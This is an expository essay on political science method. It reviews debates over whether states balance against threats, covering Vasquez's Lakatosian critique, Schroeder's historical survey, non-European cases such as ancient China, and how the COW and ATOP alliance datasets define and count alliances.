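The next revision dealt with states that fail to balance in time. Christensen and Snyder (1990) thought that Waltz's theory could not predict whether states in a system with more than two great powers (multipolarity) would tie themselves to reckless allies or leave the balancing to others. They added a variable from Robert Jervis: whether governments believe that attackers or defenders have the advantage. Governments that expect attackers to win quickly promise their allies unconditional support, as in 1914, because they can't risk losing an ally in the first weeks. If they think defence is strong, they feel safe letting others do the early fighting, as in the 1930s.

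Vasquez replies that Europe in the 1930s met both of Waltz's conditions for balancing, anarchy and a wish to survive. The failure to balance should therefore have counted against the theory, but it was treated as support for an improved version.

He also asks where ordinary balancing is supposed to occur. In a bipolar system, the two great powers have to balance by arming. In a multipolar system, Christensen and Snyder expect chain-ganging or buck-passing. This seems to leave no system in which great powers simply ally in good time against the strongest.

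Christensen and Snyder (1997), in *Progressive Research on Degenerate Alliances*, argued that their theory met Lakatos's criteria because it explained more than Waltz's without adding much complexity, had worked in new areas, and added no assumptions that contradicted the old ones. Of the three revisions, theirs has the best claim to be progressive, because it makes a definite prediction about periods it was not designed to explain.

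One such period is the 1860s. Vasquez reports James Morrow's argument that governments then thought attackers had the advantage, yet threatened states did not rush to one another's aid when Prussia fought Austria in 1866 or France in 1870. Christensen later limited the prediction to frontline states that do not believe themselves stronger than their opponent. Vasquez suspects that this limit was one more reaction to cases that did not fit the prediction.

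The variable is also hard to measure. Christensen and Snyder hold that governments in the 1930s believed defence had the advantage. But in 1938 the French general staff feared that Germany would destroy France's air force within days, and the British feared a knockout blow from the air. A coder could find evidence for either belief, depending on whether the source was an army or an air force. Christensen and Snyder suggested asking instead whether leaders expected a short war or a long one. That would help, since war plans and stockpiles leave records. But Vasquez points out that these expectations also depend on overconfidence and on memories of the last war.

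He has a similar complaint about the word "buck-passing". Britain and France in the late 1930s may have been passing the buck, balancing slowly, or appeasing Hitler because of what they had learned from the First World War. Without a rule for telling these apart, a coder can choose the label that fits their preferred theory.

### The Elmans and Schroeder

Schroeder's survey of European history found that states usually did something other than balance, which should have been a serious problem for realists. Vasquez used their response as the main evidence for his critique.

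In the letters in Elman and colleagues, Colin and Miriam Elman gave Schroeder three answers. First, they said he had confused Waltz's theory with neorealism, the wider family of theories that start from anarchy and self-interested states. Robert Gilpin, for example, is a neorealist who expects long periods in which one state dominates unchallenged. Second, they argued that Waltz himself predicts failures to balance, because multipolarity makes balancing difficult and conditions inside a state can override outside pressure. Third, citing Lakatos, they argued that scholars should keep Waltz's theory until they have a better one.

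Under the first answer, Schroeder's evidence supported neorealism, because states that hid, joined the stronger side or appealed to rules were all pursuing their own security. The Elmans wrote that "no evidence could be more compatible" with a neorealist reading. Schroeder replied that they had classified every state action as neorealist by definition.

Vasquez agrees with Schroeder, and he thinks the second answer is just as bad. If multipolarity excuses a failure to balance, then the years before both world wars are not fair tests of the theory. Waltz tends to treat only the period after 1945 as bipolar, and the superpowers then had no other great power to ally with. A scholar would therefore struggle to find any period in which the absence of balancing alliances counted against the theory.

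However, Vasquez is unfair to the Elmans on one point. He writes that they would accept only "other-regarding" behaviour as evidence against neorealism, meaning that states cared about one another's security as they did about their own. But in their letter they also accept evidence that states, taken together, did not respond rationally to outside pressures, or that domestic influences mattered more than external ones. Vasquez cites research of this kind, including Deborah Larson's argument that some governing elites bandwagon to preserve their rule at home.

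But the Elmans then weaken their own test by suggesting a broader definition of threat that includes rivals at home, as David's does. Under that definition, Larson's cases would support the claim that balancing is more common than bandwagoning.

They also concede that Schroeder's evidence is a problem for Waltz, who clearly thought that states would tend to balance, and they note that he never specified how common balancing should be. Without that figure, nobody can say how many cases of states failing to balance would be too many for his theory.

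Elman and Elman (1997) replied in *Lakatos and Neorealism* that Vasquez had misstated Lakatos's criteria and had confused neorealism with the claim that balancing is a common policy. They still welcomed his attempt to apply Lakatos.

### Waltz's reply, and what Vasquez would accept

Waltz rejected the standard itself. He held that the ultimate criterion of a good theory is whether it explains, not whether it predicts. He argued that facts and theories depend on each other, so the result of a test is always open to question. This is a reasonable view of theories in general, but Waltz's theory is meant to explain a regularity in what states do, and it has nothing to explain if that regularity doesn't exist.

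He also dismissed Schroeder's evidence as "irrelevant diplomatic lore" in a passage that Vasquez quotes. But he did offer something like a test, writing that when one state makes a drive for dominance, others arm or ally against it. As examples of such drives, he listed those of Charles I of Spain, Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler. Christensen and Snyder similarly argued that the British, French and Soviet leaders reacted too weakly to Hitler but must have balanced in the end, since Germany lost.

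Vasquez thinks this test is too easy. The Soviet Union and the United States entered the war in 1941 after they were attacked, and almost any theory would expect an attacked state to fight back. His test requires states to move diplomatically to check the challenger with their own power, and to prefer this to other strategies. Under this test, each state that does not do so counts as one instance against the proposition.

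A coder can use this to separate states that acted before an attack from those that fought only after one. But Vasquez doesn't say how many counterexamples would refute the proposition, so he leaves open the same question that he criticises Waltz's defenders for leaving open.

Vasquez draws a narrow conclusion and a broad one. The narrow conclusion is that states do not balance as regularly as Waltz assumed, and that realists should accept this and turn to other research. The broad conclusion is that realism gives a distorted picture of world politics, which is why such a central idea did so badly. He says his evidence establishes only that one major research program seems to be degenerating, and he leaves each scholar to decide which conclusion to act on.

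### Rival theories, or one theory with shifting terms?

Walt and Schweller defended their work as ordinary disagreement and refinement within realism. Vasquez saw the same work as one theory whose terms changed whenever the evidence went against it. One way to judge between these two views is to fix the circumstances of a case and work out what each theory predicts.

A hypothetical great power is content with its borders and would fight hard to keep them. The strongest state in the system is threatening it, but it has possible allies. There are several other great powers, and governments generally believe that defenders have the advantage.

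| What the state does | Waltz | Walt | Schweller | Christensen and Snyder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allies against the threatening state | For | For | For | Against |
| Waits for others to stop it | Against | Neither | For | For |
| Joins it | Against | Against | Against | Against |

In Schweller's column, the state is one of his lions, which balance or pass the buck. In Walt's column, waiting counts as "neither" because a state that waits has sided with nobody.

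The first two rows support Vasquez, since realists can claim success for some version of realism in each. But if the state joins the power that threatens it, all four theories are wrong. So the theories can fail, even as a group, if the coder records the circumstances before looking at what the state did.

If the coder doesn't specify the circumstances in advance, a case that counted against realism can later be counted as support for it. Someone can decide afterwards that the state was secretly dissatisfied, which makes it a jackal and fits Schweller's theory. Or someone can use the Elmans' broad description of neorealism, under which a state that joined the stronger side to protect itself was behaving as neorealists expect.

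Vasquez's critics are therefore right that a study can test a specific theory, such as Walt's or Schweller's. But Vasquez is right that a test of "realism" that doesn't specify a version can hardly refute it.

### Partial agreement, and doubts about Lakatos

Legro and Moravcsik (1999), in *Is Anybody Still a Realist?*, agreed with much of Vasquez's analysis but did not mind that realists disagreed. They objected that many recent realists relied on only two core assumptions, anarchy and rational states, which scholars of other schools share, and they called this "minimal realism". They argued that when a realist explains an alliance by domestic politics, shared beliefs or international institutions, the explanation belongs to one of realism's rivals. Vasquez had said something similar about Christensen and Snyder, whose added variable concerns what governments believe about war rather than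 how much power they have.

Legro and Moravcsik wanted to rescue realism by restating its assumptions to emphasise conflict and material power again. They also doubted that balancing is a strong test of realism, because more than one school predicts it. A coder who finds a high count of balancing has therefore learned something about how states behave, but the count doesn't by itself show that realists have the right explanation.

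They seem to misread Vasquez when they attribute to him the views that no theory is falsified before a better one emerges and that no alternatives to realism exist. He quoted the first from Lakatos to warn that it could protect a failing theory, and he complained that scholars had ignored the alternatives.

Other doubts concern Lakatos himself. Walt said that historians and philosophers of science had largely rejected Lakatos's model. Vasquez answered that political scientists still cited it widely. Its popularity does not show that it is sound. In the conference paper *Beyond Lakatos*, Abe (2010) argues that scholars of international relations rely on Lakatos too heavily and often misread him. According to Abe, Lakatos was content to keep a historical record of how rival programs were doing and was not mainly trying to tell scientists which theory to choose.

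If so, Vasquez's verdict on realism loses some of its authority. But one can object to testing a theory on the evidence that suggested it without relying on Lakatos. The objection applies to anyone who notices a pattern in a table of alliances and then counts the same alliances as proof of it.

### Writing it down before coding

Before coding any case, a researcher should write down the definition of the behaviour, how often the theory expects it, and what result would count as failure. The expected frequency needs a denominator, because balancing can be more common than bandwagoning even if most states do neither.

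Vasquez describes what can happen when researchers don't say in advance what would count as failure. Suppose half the cases support the proposition that states balance and half do not. A researcher could call the first group "prudent states" and the second "impaired states", and announce that prudent states balance. Unless the researcher can tell which states are prudent before seeing what they did, the labels only restate the result.

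Waltz's 1997 reply contains a prediction that fails the rule. He expected American predominance to lead China, Japan or both to balance against the United States. He named the states and the target, which is more than many scholars do. But he set no deadline, so a defender can always say that it is too early to judge. He also gave no exact definition of balancing, so a critic and a defender can disagree about the same year. A coder who accepts soft balancing could have declared the prediction fulfilled in 2003, when China opposed authorising the invasion of Iraq, while Brooks and Wohlforth would have said that this was not balancing.

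Christensen and Snyder's theory can pass the rule if a researcher adds some numbers. For example:

- **Definition:** a great power chain-gangs if it goes to war for a threatened ally or neighbour within three months, or has promised in writing to do so without conditions.
- **Cases:** all European crises with at least four great powers in which one of them faced attack, leaving out 1914 and the 1930s, because the theory was built on them.
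- **Expected frequency:** at least 70% of decisions by the other great powers, where war plans from before the crisis show that they expected a short war.
- **Failure:** fewer than half of those decisions.

The thresholds are invented, and another researcher might choose different ones, but they make it possible for the theory to fail. If Morrow is right about the 1860s, and we treat 1866 and 1870 as one decision each, the theory starts with two misses. If its true success rate were 70%, two misses in a row would happen about 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so these misses count against the theory but don't yet refute it. Christensen's later restriction to front-line states could also pass the rule, but the researcher would have to test it on crises other than 1866 and 1870.

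## Choosing whose behaviour to count: states, periods and occasions when nothing happened

A researcher who has fixed a definition and a test of failure still has to decide whose behaviour to count. Suppose a rising power threatens ten states. Four ally against it, one allies with it, and five hide. A researcher who starts from a list of alliances finds only the five states that took sides, and reports that 80% balanced. A researcher who starts from a list of threatened states also counts the five that hid, and reports that 40% balanced.

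We can use the 80% to judge which side a state is likely to take if it takes one. A government that is relying on help needs the 40%, which measures how likely a threatened state is to resist by making an alliance. If 45 states had hidden instead of five, the 80% would not change, but the 40% would fall to 8%. Studies that start from alliances already formed, such as Walt's work on the Middle East, give figures of the first kind.

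This is the denominator problem: a researcher who wants to know how often threatened states balance also needs the occasions on which nothing happened.

### Finding the occasions when nothing happened

A decision to stay out of an alliance can be harder to identify than an alliance, which has a date and usually a text. In *The Preemptive Paradox*, a dissertation on how established great powers treat rising ones, Treistman (2017) quotes the political scientist Jeffrey Meiser's warning that finding and explaining nonevents is "in some cases quixotic". Treistman still looks for them, by starting from states that rose to great-power status and asking what the existing great powers did about it.

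Great powers often did nothing to stop a rising state. Britain and France let Prussia rise in the middle of the eighteenth century while they balanced against each other, and no great power resisted the United States as it came to dominate its own region. But Austria tried to stop Prussia's expansion, and Russia tried to hold back both Prussia and Japan. Treistman's explanation for the inaction is that an established rival can do serious harm now, whereas a rising state can only do so later.

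If he is right, Britain was balancing in those years, but against France. A coder would record a failure to balance when asking how Britain responded to Prussia, but a success when asking about France. So coders have to specify both the threatened state and the threatening one for each entry in the denominator.

A count also needs a starting date. Treistman mentions a hypothesis that a balancing coalition is unlikely until one state holds at least half of the system's resources, and a finding by Levy and Thompson that balancing becomes more likely once a state has a third of all military capabilities. Suppose a state's share of power grows by one percentage point a year, from 25% to 55%, and its neighbours ally against it when it passes 50%. They balanced in all five years counted if the threshold is one half, but in only five of about 22 if it is one third.

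Leaving out hiders makes balancing look more common than it was. Leaving out would-be conquerors who were deterred has the opposite effect. Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* quotes Jack Levy's argument that expansionist states are either beaten by blocking coalitions or deterred because they expect them. A ruler who gives up a plan of conquest for fear of a coalition leaves no war or coalition to count, so a list of only the rulers who went ahead omits some of the greatest successes of balancing. The only remedy is to look for plans that rulers dropped and for evidence of why they dropped them, which is slow and will never find them all.

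### Schroeder's three centuries

Paul Schroeder's *Historical Reality vs. Neo-realist Theory* (1994) is the best-known attempt to look at everything threatened states did. He surveyed European politics from 1648 to 1945 and sorted the responses into four kinds. Balancing, which he also called self-help, meant using a state's own power and that of other states to deter or coerce an opponent. Hiding and bandwagoning had roughly their usual meanings. Transcending meant trying to resolve a conflict through a wider agreement, for instance by getting states to accept common rules that would settle the dispute and keep it from recurring.

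Schroeder concluded that in each major period, most states tried to protect their vital interests in some way other than self-help balancing if they could. He also thought bandwagoning had been more common than balancing, especially among smaller powers.

He worked as a historian, going through the main wars and crises and judging, from his knowledge of the diplomacy, what each government was trying to do. Elman and colleagues list many of these judgements. When France was the strongest state in Europe, the Dutch negotiated with it for part of the Spanish Netherlands, and Austria was more interested in taking land from the Ottoman Empire. After Peter the Great defeated Sweden, smaller powers joined Russia, mainly to get a share of the Swedish empire. Before the Second World War, states responded to Germany with neutrality, appeasement, hiding and bandwagoning, and some that had joined Germany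 changed their policy as the war turned.

In the War of the Spanish Succession, England fought against France, the leading power, as a member of a large coalition, so a list of alliances would show it balancing. But Schroeder held that England went to war for imperial, colonial and commercial gains. His estimate of balancing is low both because he included states that stayed out of alliances and because he did not count some states that joined an alliance against the leading power for reasons other than checking its power. A researcher who accepted his list of occasions but ignored motives would find more balancing than he did.

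The main objection to Schroeder's survey is that it offers judgements instead of a count. It doesn't list and code every threatened state in every crisis, so readers can't tell whether "not the usual response" means that 45% of states balanced or 10%, and a second scholar can't code the same cases and compare results. Schroeder knew the statistical literature, and in 1977 had published a historian's reaction to quantitative studies of the balance of power.

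The two Elmans criticised Schroeder but praised him for drawing on a wide range of events instead of relying on a single one. A wide range protects against being misled by one odd case, but it doesn't yield a proportion. Schroeder also reported that none of the historians who wrote to him about his article criticised its historical interpretations. This is mildly reassuring, though people who write to an author are not a random sample of the profession.

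Schroeder's conclusion could hold even if many individual cases are in doubt. Suppose someone turned the survey into a table of 60 decisions, with 15 clear cases of balancing, 30 clear cases of something else and 15 that experts dispute. Balancing would make up between 25% and 50% of the decisions, so it would not be the majority even if every disputed case counted as balancing. Once someone publishes such a table, others could test Schroeder's claim without settling every argument about motive.

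The table would also need a rule for states that changed course. Whiteneck, in *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing*, applies both labels to the coalitions of 1792 to 1815. If a state hides for six years and then fights for one, it counts as a hider if the coder records its main response and as a balancer if the coder records its last response.

### Great powers only, or everyone

Many studies avoid some of these difficulties by counting only great powers, whose decisions historians have documented best. This choice also has a theoretical basis in Waltz's argument, which Treistman quotes, that a general theory of international politics has to be based on the great powers because they make the most difference.

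But great powers are also the states most likely to balance. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, explain why a balance-of-power theorist would expect this. A very weak state adds almost nothing to a coalition, so it may as well hide or join the stronger side. A strong state that bandwagons may bring about the domination that would end its independence. States in between can be expected to hedge. Distance matters too, since a neighbour of the rising power can defend its own frontier with relatively few resources, while a distant state has to use resources to move its forces and is more tempted to leave the balancing to others.

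An invented system shows how much the sample matters. It has five great powers, each with 16% of total military strength, and twenty weak states with 1% each. Four of the great powers and four of the weak states balance.

| What the researcher counts | Share that balances |
|---|---|
| Great powers only | 4 of 5, or 80% |
| All states equally | 8 of 25, or 32% |
| All states, weighted by military strength | 68% |

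The weighted figure is the most useful of the three for judging whether the coalition can win, but 32% is a better guide to what a typical state does. Researchers mislead readers when they describe the 80% as what "states" do.

Some of the actors weren't states. In his reply to the Elmans, Schroeder complained that neorealists ignore the many other units that the European system needed to work. Kaufman and his co-editors include any body that acted autonomously towards others, especially if it controlled armed force. Their hard cases include the Chaldaean tribes of southern Babylonia, the colonies of Greek city-states and, in recent times, Hezbollah, which a coder might treat as an actor in its own right, as part of Lebanon, or as an instrument of Syria or Iran. If a dozen tribes are listed separately and most of them submit to an empire, the balancing share drops much more than it would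 if they were listed as one people, when it would barely change.

### Systems outside modern Europe

Schroeder questioned balance-of-power theory using European evidence. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) examined the theory in other systems. Scholars had developed it from European evidence, so more European evidence could not show that it applied elsewhere. The article and its companion book draw on eight case studies covering more than 2,000 years. They include the Assyrian Middle East from 900 to 600 BCE, the Greek city-states and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800 and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

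Kaufman and colleagues mainly needed to establish each system's outcome. They counted a system as balanced if it had two or more leading powers, and as hierarchic if one unit had come to dominate most of it politically and militarily. They write that in their cases "the brute outcome over and over again is hegemony, not balance". On outcomes alone, the theory would have failed. To be fair to it, they also asked whether states had tried to balance, by forming alliances, building up their forces or copying the leading state's methods, but had been overwhelmed.

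They concluded that the evidence was inconsistent with any theory that predicts a general tendency towards balance. They suggested several reasons why attempts to balance might fail or never start. Everyone benefits when somebody stops a conqueror, so each state is tempted to leave the work to others. Governments may not know which of several ambitious powers is the most dangerous. Powerful groups within a state may block the reforms that would strengthen it.

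The rise of Rome shows how hard it can be to separate an attempt from its effects. In 201 BCE, Rhodes and Pergamon asked Rome for help against Philip V of Macedon. Rome defeated Philip, and by the middle of the next century it dominated the Greek world. Rhodes and Pergamon balanced successfully if Philip was the threat, but they bandwagoned if Rome was already the state most likely to dominate the whole system. Kaufman and colleagues count an action as balancing only if it aims to check a potential hegemon of the entire system, and they count an alliance with that hegemon against a local rival as bandwagoning. This rule is stricter than Walt's, so their results can't be averaged with his.

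One difficulty with their measure of outcomes is deciding where a system ends. They acknowledge that even the Roman Empire faced powerful neighbours, including Parthia. A coder who draws the boundary around the Mediterranean finds a single dominant power, but may find two if the boundary extends to the Iranian plateau.

Duration also affects the count. The book's conclusion reports how many decades systems spent under different distributions of power. Counting decades is a sensible way to learn what condition systems are usually in, but it gives a long-lived empire a lot of weight. If a system stays balanced for 300 years and then falls to an empire that lasts 400, it is balanced for only 43% of the time, even though balancing failed only once.

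*The End of Balance-of-Power Theory?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2009) is a critical comment on the article, and the researchers who wrote the article replied the same year. The strength of the eight cases as evidence depends largely on which claim they are used to test. Waltz wrote that hegemony has led to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". A few long-lasting empires are enough to refute that, even though the researchers chose the cases deliberately. The cases are much weaker evidence that hegemony is more common than balance, because the eight systems aren't a random sample of history. Empires build archives and monuments, so a system that one state conquered is probably easier to study than one that remained divided among small states.

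Europe may also be unusual because its rulers learned that they should balance. In a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist Daniel Nexon notes that Europeans before the nineteenth century mostly thought of the balance of power as a prudent policy that rulers should follow, not as a law of nature. Kaufman and colleagues report a related argument by the historians Herbert Butterfield and Martin Wight, who believed that the ancient world had no balance-of-power system because it lacked the idea. If European rulers balanced partly because they had learned that they should, their behaviour is weaker evidence about actors who never learned this.

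### Ancient China

China is the most instructive non-European case because it began so much like Europe. Hui compares the Chinese system of 656 to 221 BCE with the European one of 1495 to 1815. In both, feudal ties dissolved, sovereign territorial states emerged, wars were frequent, and a balance of power lasted for a long time. Waltz had cited China's Warring States era as evidence that his theory applied beyond Europe. But in 221 BCE, Qin completed its conquest of all the other states.

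The other states had noticed the threat from Qin. Strategists of the time called an alliance against Qin "vertical" and an alliance with Qin "horizontal", terms very close in meaning to balancing and bandwagoning. In 318 BCE a coalition of five states attacked Qin and failed.

Hui thinks theorists have paid too much attention to the forces that stop conquerors and too little to how conquerors counter them. In theory, a conqueror should be held back because other states ally against it and because expansion takes more resources the further its armies go from home. Hui argues that a determined ruler can weaken both constraints. Bribes, threats and deception can break up a hostile coalition, since each member looks after itself and may prefer to stay neutral, pass the buck, appease the conqueror or submit. What Hui calls self-strengthening reforms, such as a national army, direct taxation and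 officials chosen on merit, make it easier to win wars and to profit from conquered land.

The same reforms would count as internal balancing if a threatened state adopted them. A coder who finds a state raising taxes and enlarging its army needs to know whether it was preparing to resist domination or to impose it. Hui prefers the term "self-strengthening" because it leaves the state's purpose open.

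On this account, Europe escaped conquest partly because its would-be conquerors were less capable. European rulers often hired mercenaries, borrowed from bankers and sold public offices instead of building strong administrations. If so, the survival of many European states is poor evidence that they balanced well.

Hui also points out that bandwagoning can reinforce itself, because each state that gives in makes the conqueror stronger and resistance harder for the rest. Counting each state's decision as a separate piece of evidence can therefore overstate how much evidence there is. If three states submit because a fourth has fallen, the four cases are closer to one observation than to four.

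The end of the Chinese system also shows how conquest can distort a count. Qin conquered Han in 230 BCE and then four more states before Qi, which had largely stood aside, surrendered in 221. If a researcher enters every surviving state once for each year, Qi will have nine more entries than Han in that final period. A state that hides keeps adding entries until it is conquered, even after states that resisted and lost have dropped out of the count.

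### Trying to balance and ending up balanced

A researcher has to record attempts and outcomes in separate columns because the cases of China and Europe together include all four combinations of the two, at least on some scholars' readings.

| | The system stayed balanced | One state came to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| **Leading states tried to balance** | The Cold War, when the superpowers checked each other by arming | China, where coalitions against Qin failed |
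| **Most states did something else** | Europe from 1648 to 1945, as Schroeder describes it | The Americas, where no great power resisted the rise of the United States |

Researchers cannot safely infer from Europe's lack of a permanent conqueror that its states balanced, or from China's having one that its states did not. A balance can survive because conquest costs too much, because states fight the strongest power for profit, or because new powers enter the system. Kaufman and colleagues cite the historian Ludwig Dehio's argument that Europe kept its balance because powers from its margins, notably Russia and the United States, repeatedly intervened against the leading state.

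The opposite mistake is to treat a high rate of attempts as a forecast of success. Suppose states tried to balance in eight of ten systems and succeeded in four, while the two systems where they didn't try stayed balanced because distance made conquest impractical. The attempt rate is then 80% and the success rate across all ten systems is 40%, but 60% of systems stayed balanced. A headline saying that "balancing prevailed" could refer to any of these figures.

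In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, a review of four books on the subject, Nexon (2009) similarly distinguishes theories of balancing, theories of power balances, and balance-of-power theory. Roughly, a theory of balancing explains when states try to counter a powerful rival, and a theory of power balances explains when power ends up evenly spread, whatever the cause. Balance-of-power theory joins the two with the claim that the pressures on states in anarchy regularly produce a balance.

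Nexon believes that the strong versions of balance-of-power theory, which treat balance as the normal condition of international systems, are inconsistent with the evidence, but he thinks a weak version can still be defended. As he explains in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), the weak version keeps the mechanisms Waltz described but separates them from his predictions about how whole systems turn out. A defender of the weak version can accept that Qin conquered China, because the theory requires only that anarchy pushed the other states towards resisting.

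Nexon acknowledges a problem with this defence. Theories that predict dominance by one state also assume that anarchy makes states care about relative power. If the weak theory consists only of that claim, failed coalitions support it and its rivals equally. To distinguish it from those rivals, its defenders would have to state how often threatened states try to balance, and whether they do so more often than they hide or submit. The coalition of 318 BCE shows that Chinese states sometimes tried to balance. To find out how often, a researcher would also have to list the years in which Qin was dangerous and no coalition formed.

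## Choosing an alliance dataset: Correlates of War and ATOP

A researcher who has chosen which states and years to study needs a record of who allied with whom. For ancient China, that means going through chronicles. For the period since the Napoleonic Wars, the Correlates of War (COW) and Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions (ATOP) projects have already collected the treaties. Their coders recorded what governments promised one another, and left it to other researchers to label the treaties as balancing or bandwagoning. But the projects use different rules for which promises make an alliance, so applying the same definition of balancing to both lists can give different totals.

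### How Correlates of War defines an alliance

COW's first list, in Singer and Small (1966), *Formal alliances, 1815—1939*, included the written alliances that members of the state system had made in peacetime. Small and Singer (1969), *Formal Alliances, 1816-1965*, extended the list and set out its rules in detail. Some of these rules are awkward for anyone counting balancing, because Small and Singer wanted to know whether wars tend to follow alliances.

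An alliance needed at least two members of the state system. Until 1919, a state generally qualified if it had at least 500,000 people and both Britain and France recognised it. After that, it needed either membership of the League of Nations or the United Nations, or 500,000 people and recognition by any two major powers. *A Revised List of Wars Between and Within Independent States, 1816-2002* (Gleditsch 2004) builds on a list of independent states with different criteria, which Gleditsch and Michael Ward published in 1999. A population threshold matters here because it removes very small states, which many scholars expect to bandwagon more often than large ones.

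Small and Singer sorted alliances into three classes. In a defence pact (Class I), the members promise to fight for any member that is attacked. In a neutrality or non-aggression pact (Class II), they promise to stay out of a war against their partner or not to attack each other. In an entente (Class III), they promise only to consult or cooperate in a crisis.

The coders read each treaty literally and turned to diplomatic historians only where the wording was ambiguous. They did not treat two states as allies merely because both had an alliance with a third. They left out the charters of the League and the United Nations, agreements that dealt only with bases, aid or training, and promises made by only one side. The last rule excluded the 1951 security treaty between the United States and Japan, so a researcher who used the list to count the states that had sided with the United States by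 1952 would have missed Japan, one of the most important.

An alliance starts on the day governments sign it, provided they later ratify it. Its end can be harder to date, because governments often let a treaty lapse without formally cancelling it. Small and Singer treated Yugoslavia's alliances with the Soviet bloc as ending in 1948, when the Cominform, the Soviet-led organisation of communist parties, expelled it. Not all the governments had renounced their treaties, but none still seemed to feel bound by them.

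When allies signed a second treaty with stronger obligations, Small and Singer dropped the weaker one from their calculations. They also dropped two-member treaties when a larger treaty of the same class covered the same states, as NATO and the Warsaw Pact did. They did this because counting both treaties would exaggerate how closely the states were tied, not because the older treaties had ended.

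Small and Singer excluded alliances that states made while fighting a war or in the three months before they joined one, unless the alliance survived the war. This is the most troublesome rule for a count of balancing, because it removes states that chose sides when fighting was close, which is when the choice was most serious. The rule was reasonable for their purpose, since an alliance signed on the eve of a war is practically part of the war. Italy allied with Prussia against Austria on 8 April 1866 and declared war on 20 June, so the rule would exclude that alliance. Small and Singer expected the rule to affect fewer than ten alliances, apart from those made during the two world wars. That is a small number for a list covering 150 years, but leaving them out could greatly affect a study of how states join wars for profit.

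### Later versions of the COW list

Researchers have revised the list several times. In *Measuring Alliances*, Gibler and Sarkees (2004) changed some of the original rules for version 3.0 and relied more on treaty texts and less on historians' accounts. When they reran two earlier studies of democracy and alliances, they found that pairs of democracies were likely to be allies only after 1945, and that before then joint democracy was associated with fewer alliances.

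The current version, 4.1, dates from April 2013 and covers 1816 to 2012. According to Correlates of War's *Formal Alliances (v4.1)*, it separates neutrality pacts (Type IIa) from non-aggression pacts (Type IIb) and records the terms that apply to each member, which makes one-sided promises easier to handle than in 1969. However, COW's yearly "directed" file, which should list what A promised B separately from what B promised A, does not do so, according to a warning in the code for peacesciencer, a software package for conflict research. A researcher who wants to know which state promised to defend which should check the treaty.

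Gibler occasionally posts corrections on his *alliance data* page, so two studies that both report using COW can have started from slightly different lists.

### How ATOP defines an alliance

ATOP began with Leeds, Ritter and colleagues (2002), in *Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions, 1815-1944*. They define alliances as written agreements in which states coordinate their military policies on matters that could lead to armed conflict. The agreement must contain at least one of five promises:

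- **Defence:** to give military help if a partner is attacked.
- **Offence:** to fight alongside a partner even if nobody has attacked it.
- **Neutrality:** to stay out of a partner's war with someone else.
- **Non-aggression:** not to attack one another.
- **Consultation:** to confer in a crisis that could lead to war.

The coders record each promise separately, so one treaty can have several. According to *Some Comments on (Weighting) Alliance Measures of Foreign Policy Similarity* (2026), about 35% of alliances in version 5.1 promise defence, just over 10% offence, 16% neutrality, 56% non-aggression and 49% consultation. These figures add up to about 166%, so the average alliance contains roughly 1.7 of the five promises.

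About 65% of the alliances in ATOP, unlike NATO, contain no promise to defend anyone. Many are agreements between states that distrust each other. A researcher who treats every ATOP alliance as a sign that its members are on the same side will often be wrong.

ATOP's coders also record the conditions attached to a promise. A state may promise help only against a named adversary, only in a particular region, or only if its partner did not provoke the attack. These conditions can change a result substantially. Leeds, Mitchell and Long (2000) note in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* that earlier research had suggested that states joined their allies in war only about 25% of the time. But an ally that stays out of a war has broken no promise if the treaty did not cover that war. Turney (2017), in a dissertation on alliance treaties, reports that studies comparing allies' behaviour with their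 obligations found that allies kept those obligations about 75% of the time.

A treaty's conditions also matter for counting balancing, because a treaty that promises help only against Germany is much better evidence of balancing against Germany than one that promises help against any attacker.

The current version of ATOP, 5.1, covers 1815 to 2018, according to the data catalogue of the Quality of Government (QoG) Institute. It ends six years later than the COW alliance dataset.

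### How much the lists overlap

The COW project lists ATOP among the datasets largely compatible with its rules, and the two use the same country codes, so researchers can merge them. Merging them shows how much they differ in size.

In the versions prepared for peacesciencer, each row is one state's tie to another in one year, so an alliance between two states produces two rows a year. Peacesciencer's *Correlates of War directed dyad-year alliance data*, which uses COW version 4.1, has 120,784 rows. *Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions (ATOP) Project Data (v. 5.0)* has 272,046, about 2.25 times as many. COW can therefore match at most about 44% of ATOP's rows, and the share is lower if some COW rows have no match in ATOP.

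ATOP's extra years cannot explain most of this gap. If they did, the six years after 2012 would need about 25,000 rows each. With 195 states, only 37,830 rows are possible per year, so two-thirds of all pairs of states would have to be allies.

Large treaties probably explain much of the difference in row counts. A treaty with two members adds two rows a year, but one with 35 members adds 1,190 (35 × 34). ATOP lists the Helsinki Accords of 1975, which 35 governments signed, as a non-aggression agreement. Over 40 years, the Accords could add up to 47,600 rows, or fewer if other treaties already cover some of the pairs. Under Small and Singer's rules, a coder would probably exclude the Accords as a statement of general principles. So the two lists may agree about individual treaties more often than you would guess from the row counts, especially since 86% of ATOP's alliances have only two members.

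They also differ for reasons that have more to do with balancing and bandwagoning:

COW has no class for offensive promises. ATOP codes the agreement that Prussia and Russia made on 8 February 1863 only as offensive. A COW coder would have to put it in a class where it does not fit or leave it out. The states Schweller calls jackals, which join a stronger state to share in its conquests, sign this kind of treaty, so COW's classes make them harder to find.

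ATOP includes alliances that states made during or just before a war, most of which the 1969 Correlates of War rules exclude. Researchers need these treaties to identify which states joined the winning side late.

**Several promises in one treaty.** In 1992 Russia and Kyrgyzstan promised each other defence, neutrality, non-aggression and consultation. COW's overall type records only the strongest promise, so this treaty counts as a defence pact. This is one reason non-aggression looks much rarer in COW than in ATOP. Neutrality and non-aggression pacts made up only 9% of the alliances Small and Singer found in force between 1946 and 1965.

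**Dates.** ATOP dates the main Franco-Russian treaty to 27 December 1893, when Russia accepted it. A researcher who uses the date of France's reply, 4 January, will put it in 1894. The difference hardly matters in a survey of two centuries, but it can affect a study that compares each year's alliances with the threats states faced that year.

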